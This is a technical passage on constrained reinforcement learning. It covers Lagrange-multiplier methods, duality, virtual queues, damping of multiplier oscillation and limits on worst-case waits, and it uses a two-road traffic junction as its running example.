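The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has the same states, actions and reward as before, plus a second quantity g that the agent collects at each step. If J_r(π) and J_g(π) are the long-run averages of the reward and of g under policy π, the problem is

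maximise J_r(π) subject to J_g(π) ≥ c

A cap on a cost takes the same form with the signs reversed, and a CMDP can have several constraints. At the two-road junction, let the reward be the number of cars that pass in a slot, let g be 1 when a side car passes and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1/20. At least one side car must then pass per 20 slots on average, so the side road's mean wait cannot exceed 20 slots.

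The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint in one score:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + λ · (J_g(π) − c)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of falling short by one unit. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r + λ(g − c). Unlike a penalty weight, λ then changes in response to what the agent does:

1. Run the policy for the current λ for an epoch of T₀ steps.
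2. Measure ḡ, the average of g over the epoch.
3. Change λ to λ − η(ḡ − c), or to zero if that is negative. The step size η is a small fixed number.
4. Retrain the policy for the new λ and return to step 1.

### What strong duality provides

For each multiplier λ, let d(λ) be the highest score L that any policy can reach. The added term never lowers the score of a policy that meets the constraint, so d(λ) is at least as high as the best reward within the limit. Strong duality means the lowest of these upper bounds equals that best reward. At the junction, d(λ) is 1.80 at a multiplier of 4, 1.75 at 5 and 2.03 at 6. The minimum, 1.75 cars per slot, is the throughput of a light that serves the side road every 20 slots.

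Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for discounted rewards when the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. If the shares of any two policies are blended in any proportion, some third policy has the resulting shares. Since rewards and constraints depend linearly on the shares, the problem becomes linear. The dents in the trade-off curve disappear, as they did when a junction chose between signal plans by coin toss.

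Earlier proofs of strong duality for long-run averages required every policy to settle into a single recurring set of states. Real junctions can break this condition, because a policy that never changes the light leaves it green for ever on whichever road had green at the start. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, proved that strong duality still holds if the agent can move between all the recurring states under some policy. It remains unclear whether it holds when some choices are irreversible. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that strong duality can fail if the limit has to hold for a range of possible environments.

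Even where strong duality holds, it does not provide a usable policy. The multiplier at the junction works like the fixed bonus for each side car that passes, so at its optimal value, 5, all policies score equally. An engineer can work out the best possible throughput from this value, but not when to change the light.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) argues that such ties are widespread. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) also stresses. If only a random policy is optimal within the limit, some deterministic policy must tie with it in penalized reward at the optimal multiplier.

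### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, it must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂, it can stay where it is or return to R₀. It must spend as much time as possible in R₀ while spending at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂.

Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But no fixed weights λ₁ and λ₂ lead a learning algorithm to this policy when the agent earns 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

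- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ every other step. That leaves half its time for R₁ and R₂, which need two thirds.
- If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that place for ever.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns 1 wherever the agent is. The coin-tossing policy is optimal, but so is every other policy.

### Updating the multiplier during operation

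Their remedy is to treat the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(a|s, λ) for many values of λ, much as Adam and Schmidtner's bus-priority policy took its weight as an input. During operation, λ starts at zero and the update rule changes it after every epoch. The agent doesn't need retraining, because its policy already covers the new value.

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

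- Some policy exceeds every requirement by a fixed margin.
- The difference between g and c never exceeds a bound B in size.
- The average over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. The last assumption is hard to satisfy in practice because each epoch starts wherever the previous one ended. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore prove a second version for epochs long enough to make the bias small. This version needs a further technical condition on d(λ) and adds another error term to the bound on the reward.

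In an experiment on the monitoring problem with η = 0.5, run for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps, the agent alternated between leaving R₁ at once and staying there. Averaged over all epochs, it spent exactly a third of its time in R₁, though it did not do so in any single epoch. With these settings, B is 2/3 and the error bound is 0.11, a third of the best possible reward. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak unless η is small, although the agent came much closer to the optimum than the bound requires.

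In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions that it had to occupy for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. The task had no other reward, so the test did not measure how much reward an agent would lose by meeting the requirements.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to many agents that coordinate their multipliers through repeated exchanges. The constraint violation approaches zero as the number of exchanges grows or the step size shrinks.

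An engineer cannot rely on the last policy when the updates stop, because no policy in the sequence is guaranteed to meet the requirements. Drawing at random from all the past policies would meet them on average, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical. Training the policy and the multiplier together, without putting λ in the state, produces the same alternation with a delay. In the monitoring problem, the policy took about 8,000 epochs to respond after λ₁ passed 1. Training a neural network this way can also be unstable.

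### On target while the side road starves

At the two-road junction, the same method can meet its target exactly while a side car waits for hundreds of slots. Suppose each epoch lasts 100 slots. While λ is below 5, the agent leaves the main road on green, and λ rises by η/20 per epoch. Once λ passes 5, the agent serves a side car every three slots, and λ falls by η(1/3 − 1/20), or 0.283η. One epoch of service therefore offsets the rise in λ from between five and six epochs without service, so the side road goes unserved for 500 to 600 slots at a time.

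Over 2,000 slots, the light spends 300 slots serving 100 side cars and 1,700 slots on main-road green. It serves exactly one side car per 20 slots, and its throughput of 1.75 cars per slot is the best possible within the constraint. Of the 100 side cars, 97 wait three slots each, so the 95th percentile of side-road waits is three slots, but the other three cars wait 503, 603 and 603 slots.

Shorter epochs shorten these gaps, but a smaller step size does not, because it slows the rise and the fall of λ equally. In every row of the table, the mean side-road wait is 20 slots and throughput is 1.75.

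| Slots per epoch | Share of side cars that wait 3 slots | Waits of the other side cars (slots) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 1,503 or 1,803 |
| 100 | 97% | 503 or 603 |
| 30 | 90% | 153 or 183 |
| 3 | 0% | 18 or 21 |

If λ changes in every slot and the light always finishes a service it starts, each side car waits exactly 20 slots. With random traffic, however, a few slots give a poor estimate of a policy's long-run average, and the version of the theorem for real epochs requires those epochs to be long. A designer who shortens them to protect drivers may therefore lose the formal guarantee. The larger monitoring test updated its multipliers at every step and still met all its requirements.

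Wireless scheduling has the same problem. According to *Optimal Slicing and Scheduling with Service Guarantees in Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2024), even a scheduler that allocates enough capacity can cause long packet delays unless it orders transmissions carefully. With regularly spaced transmissions, the network can guarantee tight deadlines that do not depend on the schedule's length.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) use "error cancellations" to describe guarantees that let extra compliance in one round make up for a violation in another. They give the first multiplier-based algorithm proven to learn without such cancellations between rounds. But cancellation can still happen within a round. If the light had to serve five side-road cars in every 100-slot round, it could serve all five in 15 slots and keep the main road green for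 the other 85, so one car in each round would wait 88 slots.

### Virtual queues

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the multiplier acts as a memory. As long as it never reaches zero, it equals η/T₀ times the total shortfall so far. Network engineers were already using such a record, called a virtual queue.

Neely and Supittayapornpong (2009), in *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks*, studied a wireless network in which a few users have limits on average delay and many others do not. For each limit, their controller keeps a number X and updates it in every slot:

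X ← max(X + y, 0)

The variable y is the amount by which a slot exceeds the limit, and is negative when there is slack. At the junction, y is 1/20 − 1 when a side car passes and 1/20 otherwise, so X tracks how far service to the side road has fallen behind the required average of one car every 20 slots. If X starts at zero, then after T slots it is at least T/20 minus the number of side cars served. So if X stays bounded, any average shortfall per slot shrinks to zero as T grows.

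The controller weighs X against the main objective multiplied by a constant V. At the junction, this rule starts a service when X exceeds 5V, so X/V corresponds to λ and 1/V to the step size. Neely and Supittayapornpong prove that a larger V brings the main objective closer to its optimum, with an error proportional to 1/V, but makes the queues grow in proportion to V.

A large V can mean a long wait at the start for a driver on the side road. X rises by 1/20 per slot, so it takes 100V slots to climb from zero to 5V, or 1,000 slots if V is 10. The wait can recur if roadworks close the main road for a morning, because the light then serves the side road continuously and X falls to zero. When the main road reopens, the side road goes unserved for another 100V slots. Without the floor at zero, X could become negative during the closure, and the wait afterwards would be even longer.

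*Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization* (Huang and Neely, 2009) found a similar effect in real queues. Under a standard controller of this type, the number of packets in the network stays close to the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which grows with V, and the probability of a deviation falls exponentially with its size. Many packets therefore wait only to keep the queue at the right level. Huang and Neely replace most of them with placeholders that exist only in the controller's calculations. When the controller has a fixed set of actions, this cuts the delay from order V to order (log V)² but drops a small fraction of packets. At the junction, starting X at 5V instead of zero would similarly avoid the initial wait.

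### A fixed reward with the deficit in the state

Each change in the multiplier also changes the reward, so the agent's estimates of future reward go slightly out of date. In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, removed this problem by putting the total shortfall z in the state and keeping the reward function fixed. If a step changes the shortfall from z to z′, the agent receives

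r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

The function Φ is zero when there is no shortfall, rises quadratically as the shortfall grows, and becomes linear beyond a set point. Each additional unit of shortfall therefore adds a small penalty at first and a larger one as z grows, up to a fixed maximum. The slope of Φ plays the role of the multiplier. Since the agent can calculate z′ from z and g, it does not need to learn anything more about how the environment behaves.

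Yu, Bae and Lee measure regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, and the total constraint violation. With high probability, both grow no faster than √T over T steps under their algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate for both. Theirs is the first computationally efficient algorithm to achieve it under the weak condition on recurring states for which Yu, Baek and Lee had proved strong duality. The earlier paper's algorithm, designed for a broader class of models, had a rate of T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

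The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, and assumes that the agent knows the reward, the constraint function and the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. Running time grows as T^(5/2), which is ten billion when T is 10,000, and also depends on the number of states and actions. In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps on a small test problem, the new algorithm's regret and violation both grew more slowly than T. Violation grew in proportion to T for two competing algorithms, and the earlier algorithm by Yu, Baek and Lee had higher regret and violation than the new one.

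The method still does not control when service happens. Over a whole run, all the Φ terms except the last cancel, so the score depends only on the total reward and the final shortfall. A shortfall of 1,000 services over a million slots is consistent with the √T rate, but at the junction it could mean that the side road goes 20,000 slots without a green light.

### Which average to limit

Every multiplier method enforces the average the designer specifies, and some averages give the side road no protection. The table compares four averages, assuming that every car on the side road waits W slots.

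| Average with a limit | Value at the junction | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of all cars served | W/(2W − 5) | Sets a minimum for the side car's wait |
| Queue length | 1 | None, or impossible to meet |
| Wait on the side road | W | Limits the mean, but allows long gaps |
| Time since the side road's last service | (W − 1)/2 | Limits the mean and discourages long gaps |

The mean wait of all cars served falls as W grows, so a limit of 0.6 slots on that mean is met whenever W is at least 15. Never serving the side road also meets the limit, so the multiplier drops to zero and the agent never serves it. If the designer instead limits the mean queue to less than one car, no policy can comply, so the multiplier keeps rising and the agent serves the side road at every opportunity.

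Neely and Supittayapornpong set a separate delay limit for each queue. They use Little's theorem, by which the average queue length equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. For a limit of 20 slots, the violation in each slot is the queue length minus 20 times the number of arrivals. At the junction this averages 1 − 20/W, where W is the average wait in slots, so it is zero when W is 20. If the side road never gets a green light, the violation is 1 in every slot, because the waiting car counts even though it never leaves.

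Discounting can undermine the limit. Yu and colleagues note that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rate of one side-road car per 20 slots corresponds to a discounted total of 5. Serving six side-road cars in the first 18 slots gives 5.5, so a controller could then stop serving the side road forever and still meet the discounted limit.

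Limiting the time since the last service goes further, because this average depends on how regular the service is. Li, Li and Eryilmaz (2014), in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Design with Regular Service Guarantees in Wireless Networks*, prove that if I is the gap between two services, the average time since the last service is

½ · (E[I²]/E[I] − 1)

where E stands for the average. With a service every 20 slots, this is 9.5 slots. Under the 100-slot epochs, where the mean gap is also 20 slots, it is 245. A limit of 9.5 slots therefore rules out the on-target starvation.

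With this limit, the multiplier can also converge. If the agent observes the elapsed wait, serving the side road every 20 slots is the best policy for any multiplier between about 0.024 and 0.026. If main-road traffic doubles, the multiplier rises to about 0.055 after retraining and the wait stays at 20 slots, whereas under a fixed penalty weight the wait rose to 30.

Li and colleagues simulated Max-Weight on eight wireless links, each with half the traffic of the one before. The variance of the gaps between services increased exponentially as traffic fell, so the quietest links had the least regular service. Their alternative rule adds a weighted time since last service to each queue's length before choosing which links to serve. They prove that this rule keeps queues stable under every load strictly within the network's capacity, and that service becomes more regular as the weight increases.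 However, their upper bound on average queue length rises in proportion to the weight.

### The multiplier as a price

Once the multiplier settles, or fluctuates around an average, it measures how much reward is lost as the limit tightens. Paternain and colleagues study how the best achievable reward changes as the requirements tighten, and the optimal multiplier is the slope of that curve. At the junction, a multiplier of 5 means that requiring 0.01 more side cars per slot reduces throughput by 0.05 cars per slot.

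A designer is more likely to ask how much throughput would rise if the limit were one slot longer. With a limit of L slots on the mean side-road wait, the best throughput is 2 − 5/L, and its slope is λ/L², or 5/L². At a limit of 20, one more slot adds about 0.0125 cars per slot. If a slot lasts five seconds, that is about nine more cars per hour for five more seconds of average wait on the side road. The gain would be 36 cars per hour at a limit of 10 slots and about one car every three hours at a limit of 100. These figures hold only for small changes, because the slope depends on the limit. The value 0.0125 is also the squared-wait penalty weight that produced a 20-slot wait.

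Multipliers also show which limits reduce performance most. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' test with four regions, the harder requirements had higher multipliers. A multiplier of zero means that the limit does not reduce performance, and one that keeps rising suggests that no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the junction had a second side road whose service took five slots instead of three. Each service there would mean a net loss of nine cars, so the multiplier would be 9 instead of 5. With both limits at 20 slots, raising the second road's limit by one slot would gain 0.0225 cars per slot, almost twice as much as raising the first road's.

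## Why multipliers oscillate in training, and what damps them

A multiplier has to settle before it measures how much reward is lost by tightening a limit, and in deep reinforcement learning it often keeps oscillating. Even with exact optimisation, the agent switches policy each time the multiplier passes its critical value. A neural network adds a delay, because each training update moves the policy only part of the way towards the best response to the current multiplier. While service to the side road is still below the target, the multiplier keeps rising with each shortfall. It is then too high when service reaches the target, so the policy overshoots, and the multiplier comes down too late.

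### One cycle in numbers

Suppose a neural policy at the two-road junction serves y side cars per 100 slots, evenly spaced, and the target is 5. Each extra service earns the multiplier λ and loses five cars net, so training raises y while λ is above 5 and lowers it while λ is below 5. With convenient step sizes, one round of training is:

1. Change λ to λ + (5 − y), or to zero if that is negative.
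2. Change y to y + (λ − 5), or to zero if that is negative.

| Round | λ | Side cars per 100 slots | Side car's wait (slots) | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12.5 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 12.5 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 1.90 |

The policy reaches the target in round 1, but λ is 8 by then because of the earlier shortfall, so service keeps rising. Round 6 is the same as round 0, so the cycle repeats forever.

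Nothing slows the policy as it passes the target, because throughput falls in a straight line as service rises. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, derives a general condition from a simplified linear model. Training oscillates when

α/η > a²/(4c²)

Here α is the multiplier's step size and η is the policy's. The curvature a is how sharply the objective bends around its best point, and c is how strongly a change in the policy affects the constrained quantity. At the junction, a is zero, so training oscillates at any ratio of step sizes.

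Convergence proofs for constrained agents usually assume that the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy. Baelde found multiplier steps more than 100 times larger than policy steps in the default settings of three reference code bases. The larger steps have a practical motive, since a slow multiplier lets the agent violate a limit for a long time.

### The saved policy depends on when training stops

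If an engineer stops training after round 3, the deployed light makes side cars wait 12.5 slots. Stopping after round 5 would make them wait 50 slots, when the intended wait is 20. The training average hides this difference, because service over the six rounds averages exactly 5 cars per 100 slots.

It is safer to save the policy from many rounds, measure the waits under each with learning switched off, and deploy the best one that meets the limit. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to choose after training, in which each agent has its own multiplier while learning and the designer then tries a range of fixed multipliers on the finished model. That would not help at the two-road junction, where service jumps from none to constant as a fixed multiplier passes 5.

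### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the usual multiplier update as integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. In one of their training runs, the cost and the multiplier swung a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They replaced it with the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller common in industry:

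- Δ = cost − limit
- I ← max(I + Δ, 0)
- D = max(cost − previous cost, 0)
- λ = max(K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D, 0)

Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves the plain multiplier. The proportional term K_P·Δ depends only on the current violation, so it shrinks as soon as the violation does. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit.

At the junction, Δ is the shortfall 5 − y. If we add a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 and keep K_I = 1, the service in rounds 0 to 6 becomes 2, 6.5, 7.3, 5.4, 4.1, 4.3 and 5.1 cars per 100 slots. The swings halve every two rounds, and no policy after round 0 makes a side car wait more than 25 slots. But if K_P is above 1.5, the swings grow.

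Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the plain multiplier, the cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested. In four environments, proportional control reduced total violations at every integral gain below 0.1, with four runs per setting.

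A larger integral gain also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the reward. The multiplier jumped between extremes, which left the robot little chance to learn its task. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task.

The designer still has to choose three gains and how much to smooth the noisy cost measurements. The right gains depend on units, since multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the gains by 10. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the reward and cost gradients to the same size.

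### A larger test with no consistent winner

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared automatic multiplier updates with the best fixed multiplier they could find. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a walking, hopping or running robot has to stay below a speed limit.

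For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then chose two cost limits per task and, for each limit, trained agents with the best fixed multiplier, the plain update and the controller. They ran every setting with ten seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor core-hours. The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit, using averages from the last 5% of training.

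| Multiplier | Highest return within the limit | Average cost over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 | 7 | 27% |
| Plain update | 7 | 4 | 11% |
| Controller | 6 | 7 | 175% |

In the remaining combination, the navigation task PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit. Average costs were 25.5 for the fixed multiplier, 25.5 for the plain update and 30.8 for the controller. With the limit lowered to 10, the controller's cost was still 27.5, while the other two methods met the limit but earned less than a third of the controller's return.

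The controller's poor results are weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tested it at only one setting, with no derivative term and both remaining gains at 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The results for fixed multipliers are more informative. Agents trained with them exceeded the limit in seven combinations even though a fixed multiplier cannot oscillate, so oscillation is only part of the problem. Another part is that training the same agent twice can give very different costs. On the running task HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, agents trained with the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds.

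The sweep also showed that a limit's effect on return varies within a task. On PointCircle1, another navigation task, tightening the cost limit reduced the return sharply below about 20 and very little above it. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing any update rule at several limits. They also ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, since a method that meets the limit on average can still exceed it in individual runs.

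### Disturbance rejection and a moving target

In January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, applied active disturbance rejection control. The controller estimates how much of the change in cost comes from causes other than the multiplier, such as noise or a shifting policy, and compensates for it. The multiplier is

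λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(C − r) + (k_d + ω)(C′ − r′) + ωk_p·∫(C − r) − r″

C is the measured cost, r the target, and primes mark rates of change. The gain ω sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts. If the target is fixed, this is a PID controller whose three gains depend on k_p, k_d and ω.

The target, however, moves smoothly from the agent's initial cost to the limit at a speed c. If the cost is not changing at the start and c is 0.1 per update, the target has covered 26% of the distance after 10 updates and 80% after 30. The multiplier therefore does not build up a large sum of violations while the agent is still untrained.

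Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with four learning algorithms on two robot tasks, pushing a box with a car and steering a racing car to a goal. The table shows some of their results, measured as the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm and task | Plain update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing car | 81% | 72% | 47% |
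| TD3, pushing | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| DDPG, racing car | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The abstract reports "up to 74%" fewer violations, but the largest reduction in the main comparison is about half, for TD3 on the pushing task. With PPO on the racing car, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the gain ω raised it to 54%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from tightening the limit gradually, which a simpler controller could also do.

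The method estimates a safe minimum for ω during training, but the user still has to choose k_p, k_d and the speed c, and these choices affect the results. On the racing car, the violation rate was 20% with k_p at 0.01 and 70% with k_p at 1, both below PID's 79%.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead trained a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. If the state includes elapsed waits, such a network could set a larger multiplier for a car that has waited 19 slots than for one that has waited 2.

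These networks tend to oscillate more than a single multiplier, because raising the price in one state also raises it in similar states that may be safe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation, with weight ρ. If F(s) is the predicted future cost from state s, the network learns to match the target

max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)

The squared penalty damps the policy directly. At the junction, ρ/2 times the squared shortfall changes the policy update in the same way as a proportional term with K_P = ρ. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* also uses an augmented Lagrangian. It attributes the instability to the objective's non-convexity, which the squared penalty corrects near the optimum.

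In this method F is never negative, so under the strict rule the multiplier could never fall. In their experiments, Zhang, Yang and colleagues allowed a predicted cost of up to 0.1, which lets the multiplier fall again. They compared the method with seven baselines, including a plain multiplier, a PID controller and an earlier multiplier network, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. The method's learning curves show smaller swings than those of the plain multiplier and the earlier network, and the best overall balance of return and cost. The PID controller also reduced the swings, but it often lowered return. The paper reports these results as graphs without a table of values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

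The convergence proof assumes that the network fits its targets exactly and that return and cost are well-behaved functions of the policy, which deep learning does not guarantee. The designer also has to set the tolerance, the multiplier's learning rate, how often it updates, and how fast and how far ρ can grow. In the experiments, ρ grew by 1% whenever violations were too large, up to a maximum of 5.

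### Computing the multiplier afresh

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, drop the running sum altogether. After each batch of episodes, their method solves a small optimisation problem for the multiplier. Unless the answer is zero or the maximum allowed, it satisfies

λ = β(C̄ + m − d)

C̄ is the mean cost of the batch, d is the limit, and m is an average of the episodes' costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. Because m depends on λ, the method finds the solution by numerical search.

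If every episode has the same cost C, the rule becomes λ = β(2C − d), and the multiplier starts to rise once the cost passes half the limit. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the multiplier is 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. Old violations do not accumulate, so they cannot cause an overshoot, but a persistent violation does not push the multiplier any higher either. If a task needs a multiplier of 5 to hold the cost at 25, the cost settles above the limit. A larger β reduces this error but makes the multiplier jump more.

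On two speed-limit tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds, the method broke the limit less often during training than the plain multiplier did. The rate fell from 38.7% to 6.7% for the four-legged Ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% for the two-legged Walker2d. The multiplier's average step was about ten times larger than with the plain update, so the cost can stay steady even when the multiplier does not.

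Some of this improvement comes from aiming below the limit. The Ant's final cost averaged 19.7, compared with 22.5 under the plain multiplier. Yu, Song and colleagues also tested a variant that starts penalising at half the limit too but does not adapt to the current mean cost, and its violation rate was 24.8%. They did not report results for a plain multiplier with a stricter limit, the simplest alternative.

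The comparison with PID used only HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent acts on camera images. The new method's average cost met the limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. PID met it in nine and exceeded it by at most 5% in the others. The PID results came from archived runs. The remaining parameters are the maximum multiplier, a temperature that controls the weighting in m, and β.

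### What carries over to queues

All four remedies come from tests on simulated robots or camera-based tasks, none of which involved a queue. The feedback loop should occur in queues too, because it depends only on a multiplier that adds up violations and a policy that responds gradually. The gains and percentages probably won't apply there, because a robot's cost comes mostly from its own recent actions, whereas waiting costs arrive late and depend on demand.

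A car's full wait is unknown until it leaves, and a queue that built up under an old policy keeps producing long waits after the policy improves. Suppose the multiplier in the six-round example responds to service one round late. From the same start, the policy serves 5, 11, 17, 17, 12, 7, 2, 0, 0 and 3 cars per 100 slots in rounds 1 to 10. The delay turns a steady oscillation into a growing one, and no cars leave the side road in rounds 8 and 9. Using elapsed waits in the constraint shortens the delay, and so does emptying the junction before measuring a new policy.

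The multiplier needed to meet the limit depends on demand. At the junction, it is 2, 5 or 11 when main-road traffic is 1, 2 or 4 cars per slot. If training has settled at 5 and traffic then doubles from 2 to 4 cars per slot, the update rule from the example cuts side-road service from 5 cars to none. Service stays at zero for two rounds while the multiplier rises toward 11.

Baelde studied demand that rises and falls regularly, motivated by online advertising budgets. The multiplier then has to move with demand, whatever the step size. A larger swing can develop when the policy learns from a neural network's estimate of the cost while the multiplier is updated from the measured cost. The estimate lags behind the environment, and if demand cycles at about twice the natural frequency of the training loop, the mismatch amplifies the oscillation. With default settings in one common library, the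 most dangerous demand cycle is about 970 updates long.

In a test with a strong cycle, the plain multiplier got stuck in such a swing in 29 of 50 runs and a PID controller did in 2 of 50, although PID did not recover most of the lost reward. Baelde recommends using the same cost estimate for both the policy and the multiplier, which removes the cause of the swing. The multiplier then holds the estimate to the limit, so if the network underestimates the mean wait by three slots, the true mean settles three slots over the limit.

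There is little direct evidence from scheduling. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) includes a toy job scheduler with at most nine pending jobs. The scheduler violated its constraint much less than an unconstrained learner did, but the comparison is based on a single run.

In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) trained traffic-light controllers with a learned multiplier on simulated road networks of 12, 16 and 48 junctions in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. They limited how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a light or a signal phase. To steady the multiplier early in training, they updated it using a separate neural network that learns to predict the constraint cost. In almost every setting, the controllers broke the limits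 less often than three baselines with a fixed penalty weight. They plot the violations during training but not the multiplier, so it is unclear whether the multiplier oscillated.

Even a steady multiplier would give individual drivers little protection in that system, because it penalises the share of lights in violation across the whole network. In New York, with 12 lights at each of 48 junctions, one light in violation raises that share by 1/576. The skip counts also rise only when the signal changes phase, so a controller trained with only a skip limit could leave one road on green indefinitely without breaking the limit.

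## Limits on the longest waits and on each individual's wait

Even after a multiplier has settled, it enforces a limit only on an average. At the two-road junction, a light that makes every side car wait 20 slots has a throughput of 1.75 cars per slot. A light that alternates between waits of 5 and 35 slots has the same throughput, because throughput depends only on the mean wait. Both lights meet a limit of 20 slots on the mean, so an agent has no reason to prefer the first.

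### Six guarantees

In this table, w is a car's wait, L is the waiting limit and α is a small share such as 5%.

| Limit on | Formula | Who can still starve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait of all cars | E[w] ≤ L | A whole road, if few cars use it |
| Mean wait on each road | E[w on road i] ≤ L for every i | Some cars on a road, if the others wait less than L |
| Percentile | P(w > L) ≤ α | A share α of the cars |
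| Mean of the worst share | CVaR_α(w) ≤ L | A much smaller share |
| Every wait, almost surely | P(w ≤ L for every car) = 1 | Cars in situations that the model treats as impossible |
| Every wait in every run | w ≤ L for every car in every possible run | Cars in situations that the designer did not list |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the mean wait of the worst-off share α. A standard formula for it is

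CVaR_α(w) = the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of ν + E[max(w − ν, 0)]/α

The ranking from weak to strong has one exception, because a percentile limit can hold while the mean is far above L. A CVaR of at most L implies both the percentile limit and the limit on the mean.

An almost-sure limit has to hold with probability 1, so it does not cover events with zero probability. If a simulator never includes a failed detector, a policy can meet the limit in simulation and still strand a car when a real detector fails. Timers, masks and shields aim for a limit in every run, which has to hold for every sequence of events the designer considers possible, whatever its probability.

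The table compares four schedules for the side road to show what each measure detects. Waits are in slots, and all columns except throughput cover only side-road cars.

| Side-road waits | Mean | Throughput | Share over 20 | Mean of worst 5% | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 | 1.75 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 5 and 35 in turn | 20 | 1.75 | 50% | 35 | 35 |
| 95% wait 20, 5% wait 1,000 | 69 | 1.93 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
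| 99.9% wait 20, 0.1% wait 1,020 | 21 | 1.76 | 0.1% | 40 | 1,020 |

### Why a percentile limit invites neglect

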